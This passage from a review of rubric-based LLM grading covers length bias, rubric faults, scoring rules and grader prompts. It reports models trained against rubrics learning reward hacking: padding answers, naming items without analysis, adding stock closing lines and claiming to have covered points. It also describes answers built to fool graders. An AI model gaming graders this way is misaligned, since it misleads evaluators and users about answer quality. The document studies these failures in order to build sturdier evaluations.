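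How researchers choose the size of the penalty therefore matters. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) drew on HealthBench Professional's method and compared scores at different levels of verbosity, without changing the rubric or the clinical information in the questions. Scores rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 characters. Varying the verbosity of the same models is better than comparing long-winded models with brief ones, because different models may also differ in knowledge. But a model that writes more may also add useful facts, so the increase could reflect better content as well as any bias toward length.

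To correct only the grader's bias, a researcher would have to estimate c from minimal pairs in which the longer version adds only padding. If padding doesn't raise the score, c should be zero. An evaluator may still want to penalize long answers because readers have limited time, but that is a decision about what makes an answer good, and the evaluator should give a reason for the size of the penalty.

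A penalty also gives developers something new to optimize. MDIA's developers cut its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters after studying the formula. If the original rubric score had stayed the same, the cut alone would have raised the adjusted score by 4.7 points. Clinicians may well prefer the shorter answers, but the higher score wouldn't show that the system had become better at medicine.

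Prediction-powered inference is another kind of adjustment, and it doesn't require the researcher to name the cue. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the researcher uses the difference between their verdicts and the automated grader's to correct the overall result. In simulations with biased graders, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that corrected tests kept false positives near the intended 5%. But some tests produced too many when the human labels were not missing at random, as could happen if people skipped difficult answers.

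In the earlier example of two equally good models, this method would correct for the closing offer if the researcher estimated the grader's errors separately for each model. A single correction for both would leave the false gap between them. The method would also miss any bias that the people shared.

### What to report

A report should state how often each model uses the cue. If the closing line raises the pass rate by 5 points, a model that uses it in 60% of its answers gains about 2.5 points over a model that uses it in 10%.

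A study should also report the number of flips in each direction, since opposite flips cancel out in the net shift, and the flip rate on identical texts, which shows how many flips to expect from noise alone. Ayyagari recommends running the grader at least five times, giving confidence intervals for the flip rate, and reporting results from more than one grader. But more runs can't make up for too few prompts. With Ayyagari's main grader, four to six of the nine gaps between neighboring models in a ranking of ten were too small to distinguish from chance, mainly because the benchmarks had a limited number of prompts.

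Finally, a study should report each model's results with and without the cue. Both versions should come from the same answers, since new answers could differ in content. Readers don't have to agree on whether a closing line deserves credit if the models rank the same in both versions, but if the ranking changes, the evaluator has to say which version fits the purpose of the test.

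## Which changes to the rubric help?

A vague criterion lets a stock phrase earn undeserved credit. Even when every criterion is clear, a scoring rule can let credit for minor points hide a serious gap. Evaluators can address these problems by rewording criteria and changing how they combine verdicts into a score.

### Rewording a vague criterion

Suppose the rubric for the woman starting insulin had the criterion "Ends with appropriate safety advice." The closing line "Stay safe, and always follow your doctor's instructions" arguably meets it, although it doesn't tell her how to recognize low blood sugar. An evaluator could repair the criterion in steps:

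| Wording | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| "Ends with appropriate safety advice." | A stock closing line passes, and good advice in the middle of the answer fails. |
| "Gives advice about low blood sugar." | "Watch out for low blood sugar" passes. |
| "Names at least two signs of low blood sugar, such as shaking, sweating or confusion." | A passage about fasting, not insulin, passes. |
| Adds: "The signs must be presented as a risk of her insulin. They can appear anywhere in the answer." | A lenient grader accepts the heading "Signs of low blood sugar" or a claim to have covered them. |
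| Adds: "A heading, a claim to have covered the subject, or general advice to be careful does not count." | An answer that explains one sign very well fails. |

Advice on treating low blood sugar needs its own criterion, such as "Tells her to take fast-acting sugar if she notices these signs." The two criteria should split the original points, or low blood sugar will count for more than before.

The final addition targets mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found in training graders, such as treating unstated content as stated. A criterion should specify where something appears in the answer only when its position matters to the reader. For example, if a user reports crushing chest pain, "Tells the user to call an ambulance in the first two sentences" is a reasonable requirement.

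Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, give names to such faults. Their taxonomy, RIFT, has nine, which they derived from experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics. The table illustrates each with the insulin case:

| Fault | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Gives appropriate advice" |
| Ungrounded verification | "States the correct starting dose", with no dose for the grader to compare |
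| Non-atomic | One criterion for signs, treatment and prevention together |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about low blood sugar |
| Rigid | "Ends with safety advice" |
| Redundant | "Warns about low blood sugar" and "Mentions hypoglycemia" |
| Hackable | "Has a section headed Safety" |
| Misaligned | "Describes the history of insulin" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Five points for headings and one for low blood sugar |

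Fixing one fault can introduce another, as the steps above show. "At least two signs" is less subjective than "appropriate" but more rigid.

Aich and colleagues planted these faults in 60 rubrics written by experts. For the eight faults that affect the criteria themselves, a simple classifier using 17 measurements of the rubric identified the planted fault 75.0% of the time. When asked to name the fault directly, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. An evaluator who asks a model what is wrong with a rubric should expect false alarms. The classifier had an advantage because its measurements compared each damaged rubric with the original, which an evaluator usually doesn't have. The study didn't test whether repairing the faults makes verdicts more accurate.

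### Clearer wording and better verdicts

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested one way to repair rubrics. Five graders from three companies applied existing rubrics, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the parts on which they disagreed most. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other parts, chosen at random. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance.

On news summaries, the targeted rewrites raised agreement among the graders by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the control rewrites made little difference. But the graders' agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. On HealthBench, the rewrites didn't improve agreement among the graders or with the physicians. Macro-F1 against the physicians fell by 0.023, which could be due to chance given the number of comparisons.

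Rewriting an ambiguous criterion can give it the wrong meaning. If "gives safety advice" becomes "mentions any precaution", graders will agree more, but physicians may have meant something stricter. The rewriting model had no human verdicts to check against. None of the five rewritten HealthBench criteria included examples of passing and failing answers. Han and Kim cite earlier work in which examples tended to help and more complicated rubrics tended to hurt.

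Testing criteria on real answers may work better than asking a model to write good criteria. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, had a model write criteria for 750 pairs of answers and measured how often the resulting scores favored the better answer. Asking for criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, and that different graders would apply alike, raised accuracy from 48.1% to 48.4%. Choosing among revised criteria by how they worked on six trial answers raised it to 49.0%, and also rejecting revisions that didn't fit the task raised it to 49.9%. With 750 pairs, gains this small could be due to chance. The check for fit still seems worthwhile, because without it 17.8% of the chosen revisions no longer suited the task.

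Telling graders which broader quality each criterion belongs to can also help. For "Names at least two signs of low blood sugar", the broader quality might be "Helps her use insulin safely". In another experiment, Qian and colleagues edited answers so that each violated exactly one expert criterion, and two graders had to identify that criterion without wrongly marking any others. They succeeded for 26.8% and 33.9% of the answers without the broader qualities, and for 30.8% and 37.3% with them.

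### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict an automated grader's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the question or the answer. They did this separately for HealthBench answers by four models. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts) was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

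Even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable, so this doesn't show that the grader hardly reads the answers. Some criteria are hard to meet. For example, small models will usually fail one that requires an exact dose. On negative criteria, "not met" is the normal verdict for a decent answer. Bagaria and colleagues found words such as "not" and "fail" more often in criteria with "not met" verdicts, which fits this explanation, but they don't claim that the wording causes the verdicts.

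Their other experiments are more worrying. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The grader judged both answers correctly in only 37.7% of pairs and got both wrong in 17.8%. The grader was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small and fairly old model. Another small model wrote the answers, so some pairs may not have differed as intended, despite a manual check.

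The researchers also reversed the meaning of criteria without changing the answers. The verdict changed as they expected for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. This test is harder to interpret, because reversing a criterion shouldn't always change the verdict. If an answer doesn't mention insulin, it meets neither "Recommends insulin" nor "Advises against insulin". Most of the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times.

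An evaluator can adapt the first of these tests to a new rubric by writing, for each criterion, one answer that meets it and one that doesn't. If the grader can't tell the two apart, the criterion or the grader needs to change.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Clear criteria still leave the problem of the total. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examined it first by editing answers to 300 medical questions, before any training. The table shows how each edit changed the average score out of 100 when the score was a weighted sum:

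| Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

Paraphrasing, which should not affect the score, moved it by about one point. Deleting the most important advice had no larger effect. If the effects add up, an answer could lose its key advice, gain the name of a medical test, and score about six points higher.

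The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B against this kind of score. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on a smaller set of criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The consensus criteria check, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text.

When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness, however. Halving the length limit during training made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1.

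Reweighting the criteria didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalized needless tests. With these weights, appropriateness was 25.3.

Aich and colleagues found weighting problems in experts' rubrics too. On average, an answer that failed only the lowest-weighted essential criterion still earned 95% of the full score. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the weights tended to be higher for less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by simulating a panel of five experts, so these figures depend on its judgment.

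### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that loses the group's points however good the rest of the answer is.

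Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if not. For a negative criterion, complying means avoiding the fault. Let fₖ be 1 if the failure clause of group k applies, and let Wₖ be the total weight of the group's criteria, ignoring minus signs. Then

gₖ = (1 − fₖ) × the product of all qᵢ in group k

score = Σ Wₖgₖ ÷ Σ Wₖ

In practice, a model rewrites each group as a short description, including the failure clause, and the grader returns one verdict per group.

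Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion always earns the same number of points. In a group, it earns points only if the answer also meets all the others. If a group has five criteria and an answer has an independent 80% chance of meeting each, it meets any given four 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time, so meeting the fifth earns the group's points only that often. If the chance is 30%, it does so less than 1% of the time, so a model that can't yet handle an emergency gains almost nothing by adding the name of a test.

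With ProRubric, naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and a needless test now lowered it by 5.8. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2. Many of the untrained model's answers had probably already failed the relevant group, so the deletion could not lower their scores further.

The table shows the results after training with different scoring rules:

| Scoring rule | Appropriateness | Coverage |
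|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training with ProRubric gave better results than training with the weighted sum on both measures, but the appropriateness score was still 17 points below the untrained model's. ProRubric adds up points from different groups, so extra material can still raise the rubric score, and answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. In blind comparisons without a rubric, one grader usually preferred the ProRubric model to the untrained one, and another usually preferred the untrained model.

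Partial credit within groups and a single overall score each worked about as well as the strict rule, so its strictness may not be what helped. In all three methods, no single criterion earns points by itself. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between repeated training runs.

Another comparison gives weaker support for rubric rewards in general. Fine-tuning the same model on good example answers, without any rubric reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same coverage as ProRubric. But the fine-tuned model did worse than ProRubric on multiple-choice tests in medicine and science.

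The size of the fall also depends on the grader. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with each other. Under a grader from the same family as the training grader, the weighted-sum model scored 69.8 for appropriateness, down from 78.0. In creative and practical writing, where appropriateness was measured with more general criteria, training on a weighted sum raised it.

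Qian and colleagues found that the scoring rule hardly mattered when they compared finished answers. Accuracy stayed between 71.3% and 73.3% with four rules, although none of them required all the criteria in a group to be met. The rule may matter more in training, where millions of attempts can reinforce whatever earns points most easily.

### When one missing phrase voids a group

Grouping criteria stops stock phrases from earning points one at a time, but it can also make an answer lose many points for omitting a single phrase. One ProRubric example concerns a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria form four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer that doesn't tell the user to avoid food and drink fails the emergency group and loses 25% of the score (59 ÷ 233), even if it sends the user straight to a hospital. It loses another 9% for failing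 the communication group if it "ends without a summary reinforcing the key safety message". Full marks therefore require a closing summary, even though grouping was designed to stop rewarding stock phrases.

A smaller example shows the trade-off. A parent writes that a toddler has swallowed a button battery. The rubric has ten points:

- **Emergency action:** go to the emergency department now (3), don't make the child vomit (2), take the battery's packaging along (1).
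- **Information:** why batteries are dangerous (1), what the X-ray is for (1), warning signs (1), storing batteries safely (1).

A careful answer might leave out only the packaging, while a dangerous one might leave out only the instruction to go to the emergency department. The mixed rule in the table gives five points for the two vital instructions as a group and adds the points for the other criteria separately.

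| Answer | Weighted sum | Two groups | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Dangerous | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Careful, plus "Take the packaging with you" | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a pass mark of 7, the weighted sum passes the dangerous answer. With the two groups, the careful and dangerous answers get the same failing score, and the sentence about packaging is worth six points instead of one. Only the mixed rule passes the careful answer and fails the dangerous one.

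Grading mistakes also matter more when an answer must meet every criterion in a group to get credit for it. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an automated grader and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 single-criterion verdicts. If a grader is right that often and its mistakes are independent, an answer that meets all five criteria in a group gets credit for the group only 0.893⁵, or 57%, of the time. Under a weighted sum, the same answer would get about 89% of those points on average.

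Giving the whole group a single verdict, as in ProRubric, keeps mistakes on separate criteria from compounding, but the grader has more to check at once. RIFT would classify such a bundle as non-atomic. Minor criteria are especially unsuitable for a strict group. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared two graders on AI-written research reports, the graders agreed least on the lowest-weighted criteria.

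An all-must-hold group is therefore safest for a few essential requirements that the grader can check reliably. A weighted sum is safer for useful but optional content, and for tasks where the user wants a complete list. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of a research question, the weighted-sum model scored 62.9 and the ProRubric model 61.1. A requirement for a stock disclaimer rarely belongs in an all-must-hold group, as the DistressBench pass rates showed.

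### Penalties for padding and self-praise

Another option is to add a criterion against the unwanted text. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, added two to every rubric in a medical training set. One required every part of the answer to be necessary, without repetition or padding, and the other required every claim to be correct. In a separate run, they instead raised the weights of existing criteria that ruled out unwanted content. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the untrained model:

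| Reward | Wins, training domain | Wins, HealthBench | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| Two added criteria | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
| Heavier weights against unwanted content | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| Same two qualities, judged sentence by sentence | 44.0% | 63.4% | 4,312 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

The added criteria barely helped, although having the grader judge each sentence on the same two qualities made a large difference. This may be because a single criterion against padding is all or nothing. If an answer contains ten useless sentences, it still fails the criterion after the model removes one, so the model gets no credit for the improvement.

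FORK, the method that Ryu and colleagues propose, combines rubric coverage R with precision P, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. It judges necessity by how much a sentence contributes to the rubric. In its simplest form, the reward is

2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose an answer earns 80% of the rubric's points and 6 of its 10 sentences are necessary and correct. The reward is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 0.69. Adding ten sentences of padding would leave coverage at 80% but lower precision from 0.6 to 0.3 and the reward to 0.44. FORK discards greetings, headings and transitions before it counts sentences, so a closing offer of help might not affect the reward.

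A criterion with more weight can help more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user, and gave it as much weight as an average ProRubric group. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. But the training grader applied the criterion badly. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the grader's "not met" verdicts on the untrained model's answers, it judged 52% unwarranted. The criterion also closely resembles the physicians' criteria that measure appropriateness, so some improvement was to be expected.

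The main evidence that a rubric change helps against self-praise comes from *AdvancedIF*, where He and colleagues added a criterion for it and reported success without giving counts. A penalty works only if it takes away more points than the self-praise gains. In the answers that Wang and colleagues regraded, claims of correctness had apparently gained more than an ordinary penalty would take away. Giving no credit for such claims is also fairer than penalizing them when a good answer happens to end with one.

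*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, goes further and uses some penalties as a veto. If the grader confirms a listed fault, the response loses all credit for the positive criteria and for its final answer. A model can't make up for a veto by adding more content, but one false alarm can remove all of a good response's credit. That risk may be acceptable when the fault is dangerous, such as recommending a fatal dose, but not when it is a clumsy last line.

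### Attacking the rubric before using it

Evaluators can also look for weaknesses before a model finds them in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe an automated method called RubricArmor, which repeats these steps for up to seven rounds:

1. A model writes a bad answer that is meant to meet every criterion.
2. The grader checks that the answer really gets full marks, and another model confirms that it has a serious defect.
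3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The revision replaces the old rubric only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. In another example, a criterion asks for a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct one contains, so a wrong definition passes.

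Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt favored the better answer 70.1% of the time. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method, but accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing bad answers. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than longer rubrics.

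The researchers also trained three models on the rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods, including all those that adjusted for length or style. Some margins were small. On one length-adjusted test, Qwen3-4B's win rate was 42.4% when trained with RubricArmor and 42.2% with the next-best method. The adjusted results suggest that the models weren't simply learning to write longer or more heavily formatted answers, but the researchers didn't measure reward hacking directly.

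Automatic repair can also damage a rubric. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a rubric's results collapsed after four rounds of unchecked revision. Checking each revision kept every measure within six points of its starting value with each of three graders.

RubricArmor looks for any serious defect, and nobody appears to have tested it on surface cues. An evaluator could aim the attack at them by requesting an answer with headings, disclaimers and claims to have covered each point, but none of the required content. If that answer passes, the rubric needs repair. The evaluator should then use the repaired rubric to grade some good answers that lack those cues, to check that they still pass.

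## Which changes to the grading procedure help?

Even with a sound rubric, an evaluator has to decide how the grader applies it. The grader can judge the criteria separately or together, quote evidence for its verdicts, or follow extra instructions. A second model or a person can then check the results.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

HealthBench uses a separate call to the grader for each criterion. The usual argument for this is that an impression formed on one criterion can't affect the scores on the others. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models on rubric scores, grades criteria independently for this reason. Sunkavalli's essay experiment supports the argument, since separate calls halved the halo effect.

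Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in a RAND report, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. They compared five grading methods on four sets of texts that experts had scored. They recommend giving the grader the whole rubric in one call, and report that this reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points.

However, that reduction mainly reflects the use of better models. The baselines were weaker models (Prometheus 1 and GPT-4.1 nano) that also received the whole rubric in one call, so the reduction doesn't measure the effect of using one call rather than many.

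Two of the other methods did break up the grading. In one, OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote the rubric as a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and software tuned their weights on synthetic examples. In the other, the grader gave a yes-or-no verdict on each item in a separate call. The table shows the average error of five graders as a share of the scoring scale:

| Text graded | Whole rubric | Rewritten into subcriteria | One call per item |
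|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 12.9% | 15.6% | – |
| Replies to harmful requests | 11.9% | 25.7% | – |
| Biology answers | 16.8% | – | 14.6% |
| Logs of AI agents ordering DNA | 5.8% | – | 9.2% |

Rewriting the rubric increased every grader's error on both sets of texts. But the rewrite changed the criteria as well as the procedure, so the error may have increased because the new criteria were worse.

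Grading each rubric item in a separate call is the fairer test, and its results were mixed. It helped the three smaller models on the biology answers but slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and it hurt all five models on the DNA logs. The biology rubrics were lists of specific items, while the DNA rubric was a single scale from 0 to 6, so separate calls may suit only rubrics that are already lists, as HealthBench's are. The improvement on the biology answers could be chance, since there were only 48 of them.

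*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) kept the wording of the criteria identical. Three inexpensive language models judged 5,003 text-criterion pairs, first with one call per criterion and then with one call per rubric. The paper compared them with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation. In both modes, each decision model was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

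The choice of mode therefore didn't affect the study's main conclusions, but the earlier test of rubric interference showed that it can change verdicts on single answers.

Separate calls cost more, though not in proportion to their number. Suppose a rubric has 12 criteria of 50 tokens (word fragments) each, the instructions take 400 tokens, and the conversation and answer take 1,000. The grader writes 100 tokens per verdict, and a written token costs five times as much as one it reads. In units of one token read, the cost per answer is:

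Separate calls: 12 × (400 + 1,000 + 50) + 5 × 1,200 = 23,400

One call: 400 + 1,000 + 600 + 5 × 1,200 = 8,000

Twelve times as many calls cost about three times as much.

Both studies measured accuracy against human grades, which is weak evidence of robustness to surface cues. To test whether separate calls help against a cue, an evaluator could add the same closing line to a set of answers, then grade the answers with and without the line, both in separate calls and in a single call. If separate calls prevent a halo effect, the line should change fewer verdicts on unrelated criteria when the calls are separate.

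### Verdicts that need a quotation

A grader that has to point to a passage can't rely on its overall impression so easily. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS around this idea. It has three stages:

1. **Fix the criteria.** A model turns the rubric into a checklist, with rules on what counts as evidence for each item. The software saves the checklist and uses the same copy for every text, so the grader doesn't interpret the rubric afresh each time.
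2. **Tie ratings to passages.** The software numbers the sentences and paragraphs. The grader rates each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes the text that supports its ratings. A program then checks that the quotations appear where the grader placed them.
3. **Match the human scale.** A regression learns from 200 human-scored texts how to convert the ratings into scores. A final adjustment gives the scores roughly the same spread as the human ones.

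Suppose one quality has five checklist items, which the grader rates 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The ratings add up to 6 out of a possible 10. On a scale from 1 to 6, the score for this quality is 1 + 0.6 × 5, or 4.

In one example, a student's essay urged readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a postwar overseas aid program. The grader gave full credit for a clear position and quoted the opening sentence. It gave partial credit for organization because the essay was formulaic. The third stage converted the four quality scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 to a final score of 4, the same as the human score. When a criterion, such as general readability, is hard to support with a quotation, the grader can report lower confidence or recommend human review.

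Hong and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, to measure agreement with people. RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and grader. Both exceptions were on SummHF, a set of news and forum summaries, where a simpler checklist method did better with two Llama models.

The other methods didn't have the benefit of 200 human scores, so the researchers also gave them the third stage. The table shows the results with GPT-4o mini as the grader:

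| Dataset | One overall score | Overall score, adjusted to the human scale | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Sentences written from data (WebNLG) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

RULERS keeps a large lead on the two sets of essays. On the summaries, its lead is within the margin of error, and with 100 human scores instead of 200, it falls behind the adjusted overall score.

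Part of RULERS's lead on essays may come from length. In the worked case, its regression uses the essay's length along with the grader's ratings, while the adjusted overall score did not use length. If people tend to score long essays higher, RULERS can learn to do the same, which would raise its agreement with people but also make it more sensitive to a surface cue. A fairer comparison would include length in both methods or in neither.

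The quotations themselves contributed little to the measured agreement. Without them, kappa fell by 0.02 to 0.05 on the four datasets, and each drop could be due to chance. Their main advantage is that they let a person check a verdict quickly. RULERS used a moderate number of tokens, about 4,800 per student essay, compared with 1,400 for one overall score and 5,800 for a method that scored each quality in a separate call.

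Hong and colleagues tested robustness only by rewording or reordering the rubric, not by changing the texts. A quotation can be genuine without supporting the verdict. For example, a grader could quote the heading "Safety monitoring" from the diabetes answer, or "I have covered all the warning signs" from an answer that covers none. The regrading in *OPD Before RL* therefore rejected headings and gave no credit for claims alone. A short quotation can also miss a later sentence that retracts the advice, so the grader still needs to read the whole answer.

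### Hiding what the grader doesn't need

A grader that can see the correct answer may credit a response that never states it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent this in RLR³, a training method for models that answer questions about images.

If a criterion has an exact answer, such as a time or a number, a model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two values. If a criterion needs judgment, a model grades the response against a written reference. The model does not see the image in either case, because it could then work out the answer itself and assume that the response contained it.

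Yu and colleagues tested the grader on ordinary responses and on faulty ones made for the purpose. The last three columns show how often it gave undeserved credit:

| What the grader could see | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Designed to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it needed | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| The image as well | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
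| Everything | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

Hiding information from the grader hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary responses, but the restricted grader gave undeserved credit less often in all three groups. An evaluator who looked only at that accuracy would have missed this difference. The protection is partial, because even the restricted grader accepted 18.0% of the criteria in responses designed to fool it.

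The same method would suit a rubric criterion such as "States that the starting dose is 10 units." The grader would report the dose it found in the answer, and a program would check whether it was 10, so a closing claim that all doses are correct would get no credit.

In RLR³, the model still reads the entire response. An evaluator could go further and have one model select the relevant passages and a second judge only those. The second model wouldn't see the closing offer or the tidy layout, so neither could influence it directly. But the first model could leave out an important qualification, such as a warning that a dose is unsafe for people with kidney disease. The evaluator would have to check the selected passages against full answers before relying on them.

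### Instructions to the grader

The easiest change is to add a sentence to the grader's prompt. The RULERS prompt includes a rule against giving every quality the same score without justification, which is meant to prevent a halo effect. An evaluator might also add instructions to read the whole answer before judging, ignore length, or keep the criteria separate. Hong and colleagues didn't test the RULERS rule separately, and it could lead the grader to invent differences in an essay that is equally good on every quality.

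Instructions can change verdicts. In *Style Over Substance*, a different grading prompt prevented most of the flips that a token refusal caused in GPT-4o mini's verdicts. But graders don't always follow instructions, as Hosking and colleagues found when they told human graders to judge each kind of error separately.

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) show in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* how much a plausible instruction can damage grading. They had language models grade a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had also graded each exam, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The researchers then added a three-sentence preamble to the prompt. It described the grader as a "HARSH teaching assistant", required the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does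 not run correctly."

With this preamble, 14 of 17 open-weight models each had an average error of at least 8 points. Three of them gave almost every student zero or close to it. The leading commercial models were affected much less. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

The two policy sentences, rather than the harsh description, were the main cause. When Habibullah and colleagues kept those sentences but replaced "HARSH" with "STRICT", "RIGOROUS" or "FAIR", the choice of adjective changed the average error by only about 1 to 2 points. Mistral Small gave nearly everyone zero even when the prompt described it as "FAIR". In a separate test on three models, the harsh description alone had little effect, while the two policies together produced errors of 20 to 26 points. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three models stop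 grading.

The effect also depended on the exam. On a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, the same preamble made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most models had graded that exam too generously, so extra strictness partly canceled the error. An evaluator who tested the preamble only on that exam might have adopted it.

Some of the written explanations contradicted the scores. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the answers that scored zero had explanations listing partial credit. Comparing the scores with the explanations could catch such failures with little effort.

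The study concerns strictness, not surface cues, and a yes-or-no criterion has no partial credit to ban. Still, it suggests that an instruction against cues should describe a specific mistake, such as "A statement that the answer covers a topic does not count as covering it." A general instruction like "Be skeptical of polished answers" could lead the grader to penalize good answers. Both instructions need to be tested on good and bad answers.

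Fine-tuning made graders less dependent on wording. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from both exams. After training, harsh preambles changed the average error by at most 0.32 points. This method requires thousands of human grades, and if the human graders favored tidy layouts, the model would learn that preference too.

### A second model as auditor

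Instead of having a jury of models vote, an evaluator can have one model review another's reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, had Qwen2.5-72B answer multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained a misleading cue. The cue was a claim that most people chose a certain option, an expert's endorsement, a distracting remark, or the user's own opinion. A second model then read the question, Qwen's reasoning and its answer, and gave a final answer. The table shows the share of correct answers:

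| Auditor | Majority | Expert | Distraction | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

An audit improved accuracy in only 7 of the 20 combinations. Kimi-K2.5 resisted three of the cues better than any other model when it answered alone, and it correctly answered 87.5% of the questions with a majority claim. When it audited Qwen's answers to the same kind of question, it got only 40.0% right. An evaluator therefore can't choose an auditor by how well it performs alone.

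Wang and colleagues choose the auditor according to the cue, which raised average accuracy on held-out questions from 80.5% to 88.4%. But their method requires knowing in advance which cue is present, and the second model roughly doubles the response time. Kimi-K2.5 alone averaged 88.6% across all the questions, so replacing the first model might have worked as well as auditing it. The cues were in the questions, not in answers being graded, so the results may not apply to a stock closing line.

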